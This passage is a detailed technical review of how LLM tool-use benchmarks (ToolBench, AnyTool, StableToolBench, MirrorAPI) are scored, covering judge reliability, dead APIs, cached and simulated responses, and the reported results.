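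Counting unsolved tasks as passes matters most when a system picks its own APIs. It may have helped ToolLLaMA score slightly higher with retrieved APIs than with the reference ones, since a retrieval failure could turn a fail into a pass. Qin and colleagues don't report how many passes came from unsolvable requests, so this can't be checked.

### How much of DFSDT's gain came from unsolvable requests

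The old rule can also distort comparisons between methods that have the same APIs. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 six times on the same 200 single-tool requests, three times linearly and three times with DFSDT, and scored all six runs with ToolEval, using a GPT-3.5 judge.

| Run | Requests the judge called unsolvable | Answers the judge called solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 | 23 | 19 | 33.0% |
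| Linear, 2 | 29 | 16 | 31.5% |
| Linear, 3 | 40 | 20 | 37.5% |
| DFSDT, 1 | 68 | 17 | 50.5% |
| DFSDT, 2 | 59 | 20 | 46.5% |
| DFSDT, 3 | 54 | 22 | 55.0% |

DFSDT's average pass rate was 50.7%, about 17 points above the linear runs. But with either method, the judge labeled only about one answer in ten as solved, and DFSDT averaged one or two more solved answers than the linear runs. The methods differed much more in the number of requests the judge labeled unsolvable, which averaged 60 for DFSDT and 31 for the linear runs. If all of those requests counted as passes, they account for about 15 of the 17 points.

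This split is approximate because the counts don't fully match the pass rates. In the first linear run, the unsolvable, solved and unsure cases add up to at most 62 requests, but a pass rate of 33.0% means 66.

The requests and APIs were the same in every run, so the number of unsolvable requests should have been the same too. Guo and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 can't serve as the judge, but they don't explain why its errors favoured DFSDT. The model's failures may have influenced the judge, since DFSDT tries more calls and so collects more error messages, which could make a request look impossible.

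DFSDT still helps under stricter scoring. Using the new formula and reference APIs, Du and colleagues found that it raised GPT-4's average from 29.6% to 38.9% and GPT-3.5's from 28.3% to 33.5%. These gains are smaller than the 13.9 and 24.6 points in the original experiment. GPT-3.5 gained only 1.6 points on new requests for familiar single tools, the group Guo and colleagues had used. It gained more on most of the harder groups, including 10.5 points on I3, though that group had only 38 requests. Guo and colleagues also found that DFSDT clearly led when they used a stronger judge and only tasks already classed as solvable.

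### How often the judges agree with people

All of these scores depend on the judge, and the papers disagree about how accurate it is.

| Study | Judge | Question | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | ChatGPT | Does the path pass? | 87.1% |
| Qin and colleagues | ChatGPT | Which path is better? | 80.3% |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Does the answer solve the request? | 73.9% |
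| Du and colleagues | GPT-4 | Does the answer solve the request? | 96.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Is the request solvable? | 65% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Is the request solvable? | 80% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Does the answer solve the request? | 68% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Does the answer solve the request? | 74% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Which path is better? | 56% |
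| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Which path is better? | 78% |

The drop from 87.1% to between 65% and 74% is not due to a weaker class of model, because ChatGPT in the ToolLLM paper was a version of GPT-3.5. The main difference is probably in what was measured. Qin and colleagues compared only the final verdicts, and a judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. If a person decides that a model solved a request and the judge decides that the request was unsolvable, both record a pass and count as agreeing. Lenient rules also make agreement by chance more likely. Two judges that each passed two thirds of the paths at random would agree 56% of the time.

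The sample sizes also differed. Qin and colleagues used 300 test requests for each method and took a majority vote. Guo and colleagues used 100 samples for the question about solvability and 50 for each of the other two questions, so their 74% for GPT-4 Turbo could be off by about 12 points either way.

That margin is too small to explain the gap between 74% and the 96.5% that Du and colleagues report for GPT-4. They tested GPT-4 only on answers by their own system, AnyTool, to one group of single-tool requests. The percentages correspond to 111 and 85 out of 115. The group had 115 requests after they removed unsuitable ones, so the sample was probably the whole group. Clear requests for a single tool are probably easier to judge than the mixture in Guo and colleagues' sample.

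Qin and colleagues were surprised to find that experts often disagreed about which of two paths was better. Some preferred a quick answer from a few APIs, while others preferred a path that checked its information against several. The judge's 80.3% agreement with people is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the people agreed with each other. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) criticises ToolLLM and its successors for reporting the judge's reliability as a single figure from a small sample, without separating easy tasks from hard ones.

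Changing the version of the judge can affect the pass rate more than changing the model being tested. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* scored ToolLLaMA with two versions of GPT-3.5 as the judge, using the version of the rules that passes any answer to an unsolvable request. The average pass rate was 32% with one judge and 51% with the other, mainly because they classified different requests as solvable. On I3, the rates were 25% and 68%. The paper's own model, TP-LLaMA, which learned from the failed branches in ToolBench's search trees, beat ToolLLaMA by only four points with one judge and two with the other.

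### How AnyTool works

Besides revising the formula, Du and colleagues built AnyTool, a system that finds its own APIs. Unlike ToolBench's retriever, it needs no training. It uses several copies of GPT-4, called agents, each with its own prompt and functions. The agents follow RapidAPI's organisation into categories, tools and APIs, so each searches only a small part of the collection.

A meta-agent reads the request and the list of categories, and starts a category agent for each one that might be relevant. Each category agent looks through the tools in its category and assigns up to five at a time to a tool agent. The tool agents read the API documentation and add promising APIs to a shared pool of up to 64. The agents work in parallel until a check shows that the pool is sufficient to solve the request.

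GPT-4 then uses DFSDT to try to solve the request with those APIs. If it gives up, it must name the APIs that were irrelevant or broken. If it produces an answer, GPT-4 reviews that answer. When the attempt fails, AnyTool adds the reason to the agents' conversation histories and restarts the search, beginning with the tool agents, then the category agents and finally the meta-agent. It removes the APIs the solver rejected and tries again with the enlarged pool. This continues until the reviewer accepts an answer or AnyTool reaches its maximum number of retries.

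In one example, a user organising a charity event for animal rights asks for a book about compassion towards animals and a random word that symbolises unity and empathy. AnyTool searches the Education and Text Analysis categories and finds a book, but a query limit prevents it from getting the word. After the retry, a different API returns "transcendental", which AnyTool's answer describes as possibly relevant to unity and empathy "in a broader sense".

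The retries are expensive. AnyTool averaged 4.6 of them per request, with about 43 calls to GPT-4 and 135,000 tokens.

### Results on the 632 solvable requests

Du and colleagues reviewed ToolBench's 1,100 test requests by hand and kept 632, including only 38 of the 100 in I3. They removed requests that lacked essential details, such as a phone number, or contained fake ones, such as a web address that doesn't exist. They also removed requests that named a particular API and those that were too broad to judge, such as one for information about popular films on a certain site.

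These are the average pass rates under the new formula, with GPT-4 as the judge. Every system used DFSDT.

| Model | Source of APIs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 8.5% |
| ToolLLaMA | ToolBench retriever | 22.9% |
| ToolLLaMA | Reference APIs | 25.6% |
| GPT-4 | ToolBench retriever | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Reference APIs | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | Reference APIs | 38.9% |
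| AnyTool (GPT-4) | Its own search, with retries | 58.2% |

ToolLLaMA did slightly worse with retrieved APIs than with reference ones, the reverse of the original experiment, but neither difference is large enough to be reliable. GPT-4's score fell more with retrieved APIs, by 7.1 points. A stronger model can make better use of the right APIs, so its score falls more when the retriever misses them.

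With the reference APIs, ToolLLaMA also scored about eight points below GPT-3.5, its teacher model, whereas it had scored two points above it in the 2023 experiment.

AnyTool's 19.3-point lead over GPT-4 with reference APIs is harder to interpret. Du and colleagues kept any request that could be answered with APIs from anywhere in the collection, so a system that searches the whole collection can solve requests that are unsolvable with the reference APIs.

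AnyTool also had retries, which the other systems lacked. Du and colleagues measured the effect of retries by removing parts of the system and testing each version on new requests from I2 and I3.

| Version | I2 (107 requests) | I3 (38 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Full AnyTool | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| Linear solver instead of DFSDT | 50.5% | 60.3% |
| One agent instead of three levels | 22.4% | 15.8% |
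| No retries | 19.6% | 15.8% |

Without retries, AnyTool scored well below GPT-4 with the reference APIs on I2 (38.3%) and slightly below it on I3 (18.4%). The levels and the retries seem essential, and DFSDT adds much less.

The retries may also inflate the score. GPT-4 decides both when AnyTool can stop and whether its final answer passes, so AnyTool can retry until GPT-4 accepts an answer. If GPT-4 wrongly accepted one bad answer in 20, and its errors were independent, it would have a 23% chance of accepting at least one of five bad answers. The 96.5% agreement with people is evidence against a large effect, because Du and colleagues measured it on AnyTool's own answers. But that sample came from single-tool requests, which tend to need fewer retries than I2 and I3 requests.

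### A larger collection helps

Du and colleagues also restricted AnyTool to random subsets of the collection.

| Requests | 1,000 APIs | 5,000 APIs | 10,000 APIs | Whole collection (over 16,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2 | 18.6% | 26.3% | 38.1% | 58.9% |
| I3 | 7.9% | 23.7% | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The pass rate was still rising steeply when the full API collection was used, which supports the idea that a large collection is useful. But ChatGPT wrote each request for particular APIs in this collection, so removing APIs at random often removes the ones a request was written for. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much real users would gain from a larger collection.

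AnyTool passed 18.6% of the I2 requests with the smallest subset, a random 1,000 APIs. That is surprisingly high, because if a request needed two particular APIs, the subset would contain both only about 0.4% of the time. Many APIs in the collection must have close substitutes, unless the judge accepted incomplete answers.

### From 67.3% to 20.4%

The manual review can't explain ToolLLaMA's fall from its original scores. Du and colleagues also ran it with the retriever on all 1,100 requests, where it scored 20.4%, compared with 67.3% in the ToolLLM paper. Several things had changed:

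- **Formula:** the new one gives no credit for refusing or giving up.
- **Judge:** GPT-4 replaced ChatGPT.
- **Date:** Du and colleagues published their results in early 2024, and the original experiments date from 2023.
- **APIs:** some had stopped working or changed in the meantime.
- **Search budget:** Du and colleagues limited their own DFSDT solver to ten API calls, and don't specify whether the same limit applied to ToolLLaMA.

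No experiment changed these one at a time, but the formula is probably not the whole explanation. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* kept credit for unsolvable requests and still measured a pass rate of only 32% or 51% for ToolLLaMA, depending on the judge. Access was also limited in that experiment, since some APIs allowed each account only five calls a month. The paper suggests that changes to the APIs had made some test requests unsolvable, and that some of what ToolLLaMA had learned no longer applied.

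AnyTool scored 44.8% on the full set, 13.4 points lower than on the 632 requests, while ToolLLaMA with the retriever was only 2.5 points lower, so the manual review widened AnyTool's lead. The two AnyTool averages correspond to about 505 passes out of 1,100 and 369 out of 632. If the results on the 632 were the same in both tests, GPT-4 marked about 136 of the 468 removed requests, or 29%, as solved by AnyTool. Some of those requests were probably answerable, since naming an API or being too broad doesn't make a request impossible. For others, GPT-4 may have accepted answers it should have rejected.

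Du and colleagues tried to avoid unsolvable requests in AnyToolBench, a new set of 400. GPT-4 explored the collection, tested APIs, and wrote each request from the responses it received. It also wrote a reference solution, which Du and colleagues checked. AnyTool passed 73.8%, GPT-4 with the ToolBench retriever 36.6% and ToolLLaMA with the same retriever 18.9%. The test favours AnyTool, because GPT-4 had explored the APIs by category and tool, as AnyTool does. Writing requests this way also didn't make them more natural. One asks for the top songs on Spotify, the win-loss records of American football teams and a "hello world" placeholder text, all for the same business presentation.

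### Scoring after AnyTool

Other researchers adopted the new formula. *EcoAct* (2024), a paper on making tool use cheaper, repeats the criticism of ToolEval and scores its experiments on the manually reviewed requests. But the new formula excludes requests that can't be solved, so a model gets no credit for recognising them.

*Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) brings back tasks with missing information or tools. Its benchmark has 575 ordinary examples, 599 with missing information and 575 with missing tools. Five GPT-4o judges vote on whether the answer solves the request, and a separate measure records whether the model noticed that something was missing. A refusal can therefore count as awareness without raising the pass rate.

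LLM judges have improved but can still be inaccurate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts 98.2% of the time but with the scoring built into the benchmark τ²-bench only 56.2% of the time. ToolEval relied on repeated votes, which make a verdict more consistent but can't correct an error the judge makes every time.

Scoring by program also produces errors. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review 496 results from four newer tool-calling benchmarks, two scored mainly by program and two by LLM judges. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 18.5% of tasks, ranging from 9.8% to 30.5% across the benchmarks. τ²-bench's retail tasks, which had the lowest disagreement rate, are scored mainly by checking the final state of a database. In one task, a customer wanted to return two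 orders, and the model transferred the customer to a human without returning either. The expected final state was an unchanged database, so the model passed.

Vaghasiya and colleagues' own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, combines the two approaches. A program checks whether the required change took place, and an LLM judge assesses only qualities such as how clearly the model communicated. The judge can't override a failed check. The benchmark's verdicts agreed with the experts' in 401 of 420 cases, and in the other 19 it failed an answer that the experts accepted. The check is possible because the tasks run in a controlled environment that a program can inspect, which ToolBench's live APIs don't provide.

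## StableToolBench: how many endpoints stopped working, and a cached substitute

In early 2024, Guo and colleagues called all 16,464 of ToolBench's APIs again, and fewer than half responded. Their benchmark, StableToolBench, keeps ToolBench's tasks but puts a server between the model and the live services. The server replays stored responses and uses GPT-4 to simulate any it can't get another way.

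### The scan of 16,464 APIs

GPT-4 Turbo read each API's documentation and wrote a call for it. Guo and colleagues sent the calls with the shared key that ToolBench issues to its users, so that the results would match what those users experience. They then sorted the responses by keyword, for example putting those that contained "not found" or a 404 message into a group for missing endpoints. Responses with no error message and no matching keyword counted as successes.

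| Result | APIs | Share of all APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 7,311 | 44.4% |
| Refused authorisation | 1,058 | 6.4% |
| Unavailable: parsing error | 4,247 | 25.8% |
| Unavailable: could not connect | 2,426 | 14.7% |
| Unavailable: parameters had changed | 591 | 3.6% |
| Unavailable: not found | 583 | 3.5% |
| Unavailable: other errors | 248 | 1.5% |

Guo and colleagues count everything except the successes as unstable, which gives 55.6%, probably an overestimate of how many services had failed. More than half of the 8,095 unavailable APIs had parsing errors caused by mistakes in processing the local copy of the documentation, so these calls don't show whether the providers' servers still worked. Guo and colleagues corrected the documentation files for their own benchmark, but the published counts are from before the correction.

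About 30% of the collection had failed if all 4,247 of those APIs still worked, 56% if none did, and about 40% if they failed at the same rate as the other 12,217.

Even the 30% includes some APIs that still worked. The 1,058 refusals occurred because ToolBench's key had no access, and a researcher with a separate subscription might have been able to use some of those APIs. The "could not connect" group includes timeouts and rate limits, which can clear up within minutes. GPT-4 Turbo may also have caused some of the failures. It was instructed to write 100 to 500 words "containing rich information" for each call, which makes little sense for an API that needs only a city name. Guo and colleagues seem to have adapted these instructions from the prompt they used for inventing responses.

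The keywords could also misclassify responses in either direction. A train timetable that mentions a "connection" would count as a failure to connect, and a message that the monthly quota has run out would count as a success if its error field were empty and it contained none of the keywords. The scan is therefore rough, but even its lower bound means that nearly a third of ToolBench's APIs stopped working in about a year, at least for anyone using the shared key.

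### The failed reproduction

Guo and colleagues also tried to repeat part of the ToolLLM paper's experiment. They used the same version of ChatGPT, the second release of ToolLLaMA, the original scoring method and the 200 new requests that each involved a single familiar tool.

| Model and method | Reported in 2023 | Reproduced in 2024 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, linear run | 41.5% | 35.2% | −15% |
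| ChatGPT, DFSDT | 54.5% | 53.2% | −2% |
| ToolLLaMA, linear run | 25.0% | 15.0% | −40% |
| ToolLLaMA, DFSDT | 57.0% | 34.0% | −40% |

The StableToolBench paper reports a 32.5% fall for ChatGPT's linear run, which does not match the two scores beside it. A fall of that size would have left ChatGPT at 28.0%. The lower of the two scores is more likely to be right than the percentage, because Guo and colleagues got between 31.5% and 37.5% in three other linear runs on the same requests.

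ChatGPT's changes are small enough to be chance, but ToolLLaMA's are not. Dead endpoints don't explain ToolLLaMA's changes well, since ChatGPT was calling the same APIs. The old scoring rule may have partly protected ChatGPT's scores by giving credit for requests that looked unsolvable because APIs were broken, but the same judge assessed ToolLLaMA's requests.

Faulty code may also have contributed to the drop. In September 2024, Guo and colleagues announced on the project's page that they had found problems in the code that ran ToolLLaMA, and they replaced its scores on their new benchmark. They did not say whether the reproduction had used the same code. If it had, the faulty code caused some of ToolLLaMA's decline, and the 23-point drop is poor evidence of how much dead APIs matter.

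### Switching off working tools

In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues isolated the effect of dead APIs by switching off a random 10%, 20% or 50% of the tools that had passed the scan. A call to a disabled tool returned an empty error field and the message "This API did not return any useful information". The models attempted the same group of single-tool requests, and a GPT-4 judge scored the answers under the new benchmark's rules. Scores dropped considerably as more tools were switched off.

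This is better evidence than the reproduction, because the models, judge and requests stayed the same and only the APIs changed.

### Cache, live call, simulation

StableToolBench's server takes the place of RapidAPI. For each call the model makes, it follows this rule:

```
respond(API, arguments):
    if the cache has a response to exactly this call:
        return it
    send the call to the live API
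    if that succeeds:
        save the response and return it
    otherwise:
        have GPT-4 Turbo write a response, using
            the API's documentation and
            up to five real calls to it from the cache
        save the response and return it
```

StableToolBench tries the live API after checking the cache and simulates a response only as a last resort, to keep as much real data in the test as possible. For the simulation, GPT-4 Turbo gets the API's documentation and up to five real examples from the cache, so that its responses resemble the API's own. Sometimes the cache has no examples, and GPT-4 Turbo gets only the documentation.

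Once the server has answered a call, it saves the response, and anyone using that cache gets the same answer to the same call, whether the answer was real or invented. This makes the test repeatable, but the saved answers are never updated, so a model that asks for today's weather in London may get a temperature from February 2024.

The cache looks up a stored response by category, tool, API name and arguments, and the arguments have to match. If one model calls a weather API with latitude 51.508 and another uses 51.51, the second call misses the cache. It goes to the live service or to GPT-4 Turbo, which could return sunny weather for one request and rain for the other.

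Simulated responses can also contradict each other within one task, because GPT-4 Turbo is given each call without the earlier part of the conversation. For example, if the API that looks up Houston's location ID is dead, GPT-4 Turbo makes up an ID. If the model being tested passes that ID to a hotel API that still works, the API will either reject it or list hotels in whatever city the ID belongs to. A server that mixes real and simulated data is least reliable on calls that depend on earlier results, which are the hardest part of tool use.

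To run the server, Guo and colleagues tell users to supply an OpenAI key, to pay for the simulations, and a ToolBench key, for the live calls. The project's page gives an email address for people who applied for a ToolBench key and have waited a long time for a reply. Results from different laboratories can diverge over time, because each copy of the server can store its own new responses.

### How much the cache covers

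Guo and colleagues filled the cache from three sources and removed records whose text matched most of the error keywords from the scan. They kept some error messages to stay closer to real conditions.

| Source of recorded calls | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench's training data | 58,105 | 25,995 |
| ToolBench's released test runs | 5,921 | 2,393 |
| Guo and colleagues' own experiments | 255,828 | 136,592 |
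| **Sum** | **319,854** | **164,980** |

The paper gives the total before filtering as 352,630, which is about 33,000 more than its three parts. The total after filtering is consistent.

The filter removed 55% of the records from ToolBench's training data. Some of those were presumably good responses that contained a keyword, but the figure suggests that a large share of the distinct calls in the training data had returned errors, and ToolLLaMA learned from solution paths that included them.

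Guo and colleagues measured the cache's hit rate, the share of calls it could answer, by running four models with each method. They did this with three versions of the cache: the starting one built only from ToolBench's own records, a later one with 151,152 entries, and the final one with 164,980.

| Model and method | Starting cache | 151,152 entries | Final cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), linear | 11.7% | 36.2% | 96.7% |
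| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), DFSDT | 11.6% | 34.5% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), linear | 11.7% | 36.2% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), DFSDT | 11.7% | 35.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023), linear | 11.8% | 35.1% | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023), DFSDT | 11.4% | 34.5% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, linear | 11.6% | 35.0% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, DFSDT | 11.8% | 34.5% | 77.8% |

Guo and colleagues treat the two November-era models as a test of how the cache handles new models, and conclude that hit rates above 75% are high enough to reduce instability significantly. The middle column makes this doubtful, because adding the last 13,828 entries, only 8% of the final cache, more than doubled the hit rate for every model. The most likely reason is that those entries were calls the same models had made on the same tasks in earlier runs. The final column would then mostly measure how often a model repeats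 its earlier calls.

A model that has never been run on the server would probably score closer to the middle column, or lower. Most of its calls would go to the live APIs or to GPT-4 Turbo the first time, and only later runs would be stable. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know whether the cache would work for future methods, and planned to keep updating it. A cache hit may also return a simulated response, since the cache stores those too.

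### 765 tasks and the solvable pass rate

Guo and colleagues decided in advance which requests were solvable, rather than having a judge decide in every run. They had GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 vote on each of ToolBench's 1,100 test requests and kept the 765 that a majority judged solvable. The models were supposed to reject a request if it contained invalid information, such as a fake email address, or lacked something essential, such as the name of a restaurant.

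The filter removed a much larger share of the multi-tool requests. It kept 163 of the 200 new requests for familiar single tools, but only 61 of the 100 multi-tool requests in I3. Du and colleagues' manual review had kept 632 requests overall and 38 in I3, so the models' vote was considerably more lenient.

On a sample of 100 requests, Claude 2 agreed with human annotators 71% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo 80% and Gemini Pro 82%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 87% of the time. Language models tend to misjudge many of the same cases, so the real figure is probably lower, and some of the 765 requests are likely to be unsolvable.

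The models voted on whether each request was solvable after reading the requests and tool descriptions, without calling any APIs. A request can therefore count as solvable even if every API it needs has shut down. This fits the rest of the design, because the server supplies a response anyway.

The solvable pass rate is the average score on these 765 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo marks each answer as solved, unsolved or unsure, which according to the paper earn 1, 0.5 and 0 points respectively. The last two scores are almost certainly swapped, since they would reward a clear failure more than a doubtful success. ToolLLaMA scored 33.6% on one group of requests in a linear run. If unsolved answers earned half a point, at least about a third of its answers there would have to be unsure, but the judge in Guo and colleagues' test of the old scoring marked only 5% to 11% of answers unsure.

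So a model that solves 50 of 100 tasks, fails 40 and leaves the judge unsure about 10 should score 55%. This gives the same average score as the old practice of deciding unsure cases at random, but without the randomness.

StableToolBench also has a solvable win rate, which works like ToolEval's win rate but uses only these tasks, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

### Scores, and a change of judge

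Guo and colleagues published two sets of scores. For the first, in the paper, they used a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge because GPT-3.5 had given unstable verdicts. They found that the preview version could also be unstable, and in June 2024 they replaced it with the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The second set uses the new judge to mark answers that the models had given in February.

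| Model | Linear, first judge | DFSDT, first judge | Linear, second judge | DFSDT, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 49.1% | 68.1% | 46.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 52.1% | 69.9% | 48.8% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 55.4% | 69.7% | 48.2% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.8% | 73.2% | 53.1% | 60.6% |
| ToolLLaMA | 38.9% | 58.7% | 48.2% | 54.6% |

ToolLLaMA's second set of scores comes from new runs with the corrected code, so it reflects two changes at once.

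With DFSDT, the order of the OpenAI models changed almost completely. GPT-3.5 from June 2023 went from last of the four to first, and GPT-4 Turbo from first to third. The paper's margins of one or two points come only from having the judge mark the same answers three times. Each model attempted the tasks only once, and with 765 tasks, chance can move a score by three or four points either way. The gaps between the models are small, so neither set of scores can reliably rank these four when they use DFSDT.

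GPT-4 Turbo also voted on which tasks were solvable, simulated API responses, judged the answers and was one of the models tested. It might have favoured itself, because it judged answers based on responses written in its own style, and it did rank first in the paper. It fell to third under a newer version of the same judge, which is some evidence against a strong bias. But its win rate stayed the highest under both judges, at 70% or more, so which model looks best also depends on the measure.

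DFSDT beat the linear run for every model under both judges. With the second judge, it added 16 points for the June 2023 GPT-3.5 and between 6 and 13 for the others. ToolLLaMA gained only 6.4 points from DFSDT with the corrected code, compared with 37.7 in the original experiment. Its linear score rose by more than nine points, even though the new judge gave every other model a lower score. This put ToolLLaMA's linear run level with that of the June 2023 GPT-4, so the faulty code had been hiding much of what ToolLLaMA learned from ToolBench.

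### Does it matter if the responses are invented?

Guo and colleagues repeated the switching-off experiment with their server in place, sending calls to disabled tools straight to the simulator. With half the working tools disabled, each of the eight combinations of model and method scored within two points of its result with all of them on.

StableToolBench also varied the simulator, using two versions of GPT-4 Turbo at two temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Scores were again fairly steady. GPT-4 Turbo with DFSDT scored between 73.2% and 77.3%, depending on the simulator.

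These results show that the scores are stable, as expected, because the simulator always returns something usable and the judge has no record of the true answer to check against. A model that relays a hotel price the simulator invented scores as well as one that relays a real price.

Guo and colleagues regard that as acceptable because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the model can use the tool. A simulated weather API therefore only needs to return a reasonable temperature, not the actual one. This argument is fair for tasks where the model just reports what an API returned, but weaker where the model should notice that a response is wrong or where the next call depends on the exact value.

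To check that the simulated responses were reasonable, StableToolBench sampled 70 working APIs and showed three annotators pairs of responses to the same call, one real and one simulated. They judged which was more like an actual API response, which followed the documented format more closely and which better fulfilled the call. They often couldn't choose between the two. When they had a preference, they tended to pick the simulated response as more realistic.

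The annotators' preference for the simulated responses is a little worrying. They had the API's description to go by, and GPT-4 Turbo writes its responses from the same documentation, so it has an advantage on any question about matching the description. Real services often differ from their documentation, so if people find the simulated responses more convincing than real ones, the simulator is probably behaving as the documentation describes rather than as the service does. The sample also included only APIs that still worked. The simulator is most needed for those that don't, and some of them have few or no real examples to imitate.

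To check variety further, Guo and colleagues converted real and simulated responses from 246 APIs to embeddings, and the two sets occupied similar regions. They also called each of 60 simulated APIs five times with different arguments, and only two APIs gave the same response twice, so the simulator doesn't just return a stock reply. Neither check tests whether it gives consistent facts when a model asks about the same hotel in two ways.

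### A server that never reports an error

The simulator's prompt instructs GPT-4 Turbo to imagine that it is an API server and reply in JSON with two fields, `error` and `response`. The `error` field must be empty, and the response must be "effective and have practical content", in about 100 to 200 words. If the real examples are mostly error messages, GPT-4 Turbo should disregard them and use its own judgment.

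Without these instructions, a simulator that faithfully imitated a dead API would return a 404, leaving the benchmark with the same problem as before. But the instructions also remove legitimate errors. If a model leaves out a required parameter, a real service normally refuses the call, and the model has to read the error message and correct itself. The simulator has to produce useful content regardless. For example, it would presumably accept a date in any format for EntreAPI Faker's `refDate` parameter.

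The problem also affects APIs that still work. When a live call fails, the server has to distinguish an outage from a mistake by the model. The scan's keywords don't separate the two, because they also count an error message about a wrong parameter as a failed call. If the server relied on them, it would pass the model's bad call to the simulator, which would return a successful response.

This affects any comparison of planning methods. In Ye and colleagues' tests, DFSDT helped mainly by letting the model recover from its own bad calls, and an environment that accepts such calls without returning errors tests recovery much less. Some errors still come from the live services and from messages that Guo and colleagues left in the cache, so the server's name, "virtual API server", is more accurate than "error-free".

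Simulation removes other difficulties too. RestGPT and ToolBench both needed ways to shorten long responses, but a simulated response of 200 words is already short. Simulated searches will also tend to return results when they should find none, as with a film that doesn't exist or a hotel with no rooms. The sample call in the published prompt is to an API named "Checkhealth", in the Logistics category. Its name suggests that it reports whether the service is running, and under these instructions the answer will nearly always be yes.

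A high solvable pass rate is therefore decent evidence that a model can choose suitable APIs, write plausible calls and combine the results into an answer. It is weak evidence of how well the model would handle the services that ToolBench originally collected, because using those services largely means dealing with the failures that this server was designed to remove.

### RapidAPI after its sale

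Eight months after the StableToolBench paper appeared, the Finnish telecoms equipment maker Nokia bought the technology and the research and development unit of Rapid, as RapidAPI's parent company had become known. The purchase included the public marketplace, according to Wooden (2024), in *Nokia reinforces its API push with purchase of Rapid*. Reuters' *Nokia buys world's largest API hub to cash in on 5G* (2024) reported the deal on 13 November 2024 and attributed it to Nokia's search for more revenue from its 5G and 4G networks.

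Fierce Network's *Nokia's new API strategy does not 'feed developers the telco story'* reports that Rapid was founded in 2015 by 17-year-old Iddo Gino, reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2022, and had four million developers. When Nokia announced the purchase, it wrote of "thousands of active developers". The two figures may count different things, but if far fewer developers were active than registered, that would help explain why so many listings were left unmaintained.

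Nokia planned to combine Rapid's technology with its own platform for network APIs, which let an application use features of a mobile network. The plan did not include public APIs such as those for cat facts or dummy text, but the public marketplace seems to have survived. In June 2026, RapidAPI still had documentation for listing and using public APIs on rapidapi.com, although the newest dated release notes in its index were from June 2025. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service, has a version of RapidAPI's terms dated 13 May 2026, which describes the API Hub as "a hosting platform only" and disclaims liability for misuse of the APIs on it.

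ToolBench's code has gone unchanged for longer, since May 2025, and the project had 167 open issues in October 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of software projects. A copy of ToolBench's project page on Trendshift directs users to StableToolBench for a stable server they can run themselves.

Guo and colleagues were also dissatisfied with GPT-4 as a simulator, because it was expensive and OpenAI could change the model even without changing its version number. They thought the lasting solution was an open model trained to simulate APIs, but considered the open models of early 2024 too weak. According to its Hugging Face page, the project crawled RapidAPI's tools again in April 2024 and used the new collection to train such a model.

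## MirrorAPI: a model trained to imitate 7,000 APIs

*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* introduces a new simulator, MirrorAPI, which Guo and colleagues made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on recorded calls to about 7,500 RapidAPI APIs. StableToolBench's prompted simulator had only an API's documentation and at most five real responses. Guo and colleagues argue that documentation can't capture all the logic behind a service, so a simulator must also learn from the service's real responses.

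### Collecting the calls

Guo and colleagues crawled RapidAPI's current tools and documentation and sent each API a trial call to find the ones that worked. A language model given only the documentation tends to write simple, similar requests, so they generated requests in two steps. The model first invented situations in which someone might use the API, at a high temperature for variety, and then wrote requests to fit those situations, at a low temperature for accuracy. They made 200 calls to each working API this way and tried each failed call up to three times.

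They used StableToolBench's keywords to remove most failed calls but kept about 10,000 that failed because of a bad request, such as one missing a required parameter. MirrorAPI could learn from these to reject bad requests, which the prompted simulator's instructions did not allow. GPT-4o then removed responses that did not match the API's documentation and wrote extra request-response pairs based on real ones, partly to add data for APIs with few examples.

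The finished dataset has 95,872 pairs across all 49 categories. Calling 7,500 APIs 200 times each would have produced 1.5 million calls, so Guo and colleagues kept at most about one in 16. They don't report how many of the pairs GPT-4o invented.

Because of the documentation check, MirrorAPI's training data contains few responses that contradict the documentation, which limits what the model can learn. It can still learn what the documentation omits, such as the names of the fields in a response. The test data went through the same check, so the tests don't cover responses that contradict the documentation well either.

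### One request and two kinds of output

TTSKraken, one of the tools in the crawl, has an API with very short documentation:

```
API name:             List Languages
Description:          Get a list of currently supported languages.
Required parameters:  none
Optional parameters:  none
```

The invented situation is that someone is making a maths video for children and wants voiceovers in several languages. The model's request is:

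```
{
  "category": "Artificial_Intelligence",
  "tool_name": "TTSKraken",
  "api_name": "List Languages",
  "tool_input": "{}"
}
```

MirrorAPI can answer in two modes, and a tag at the start of the prompt selects one. In the direct mode, it returns only what the API would return:

```
{ "error": "", "response": "..." }
```

In the reasoning mode, it first writes how the API probably works:

```
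{ "mechanism_of_the_api": "...", "error": "", "response": "..." }
```

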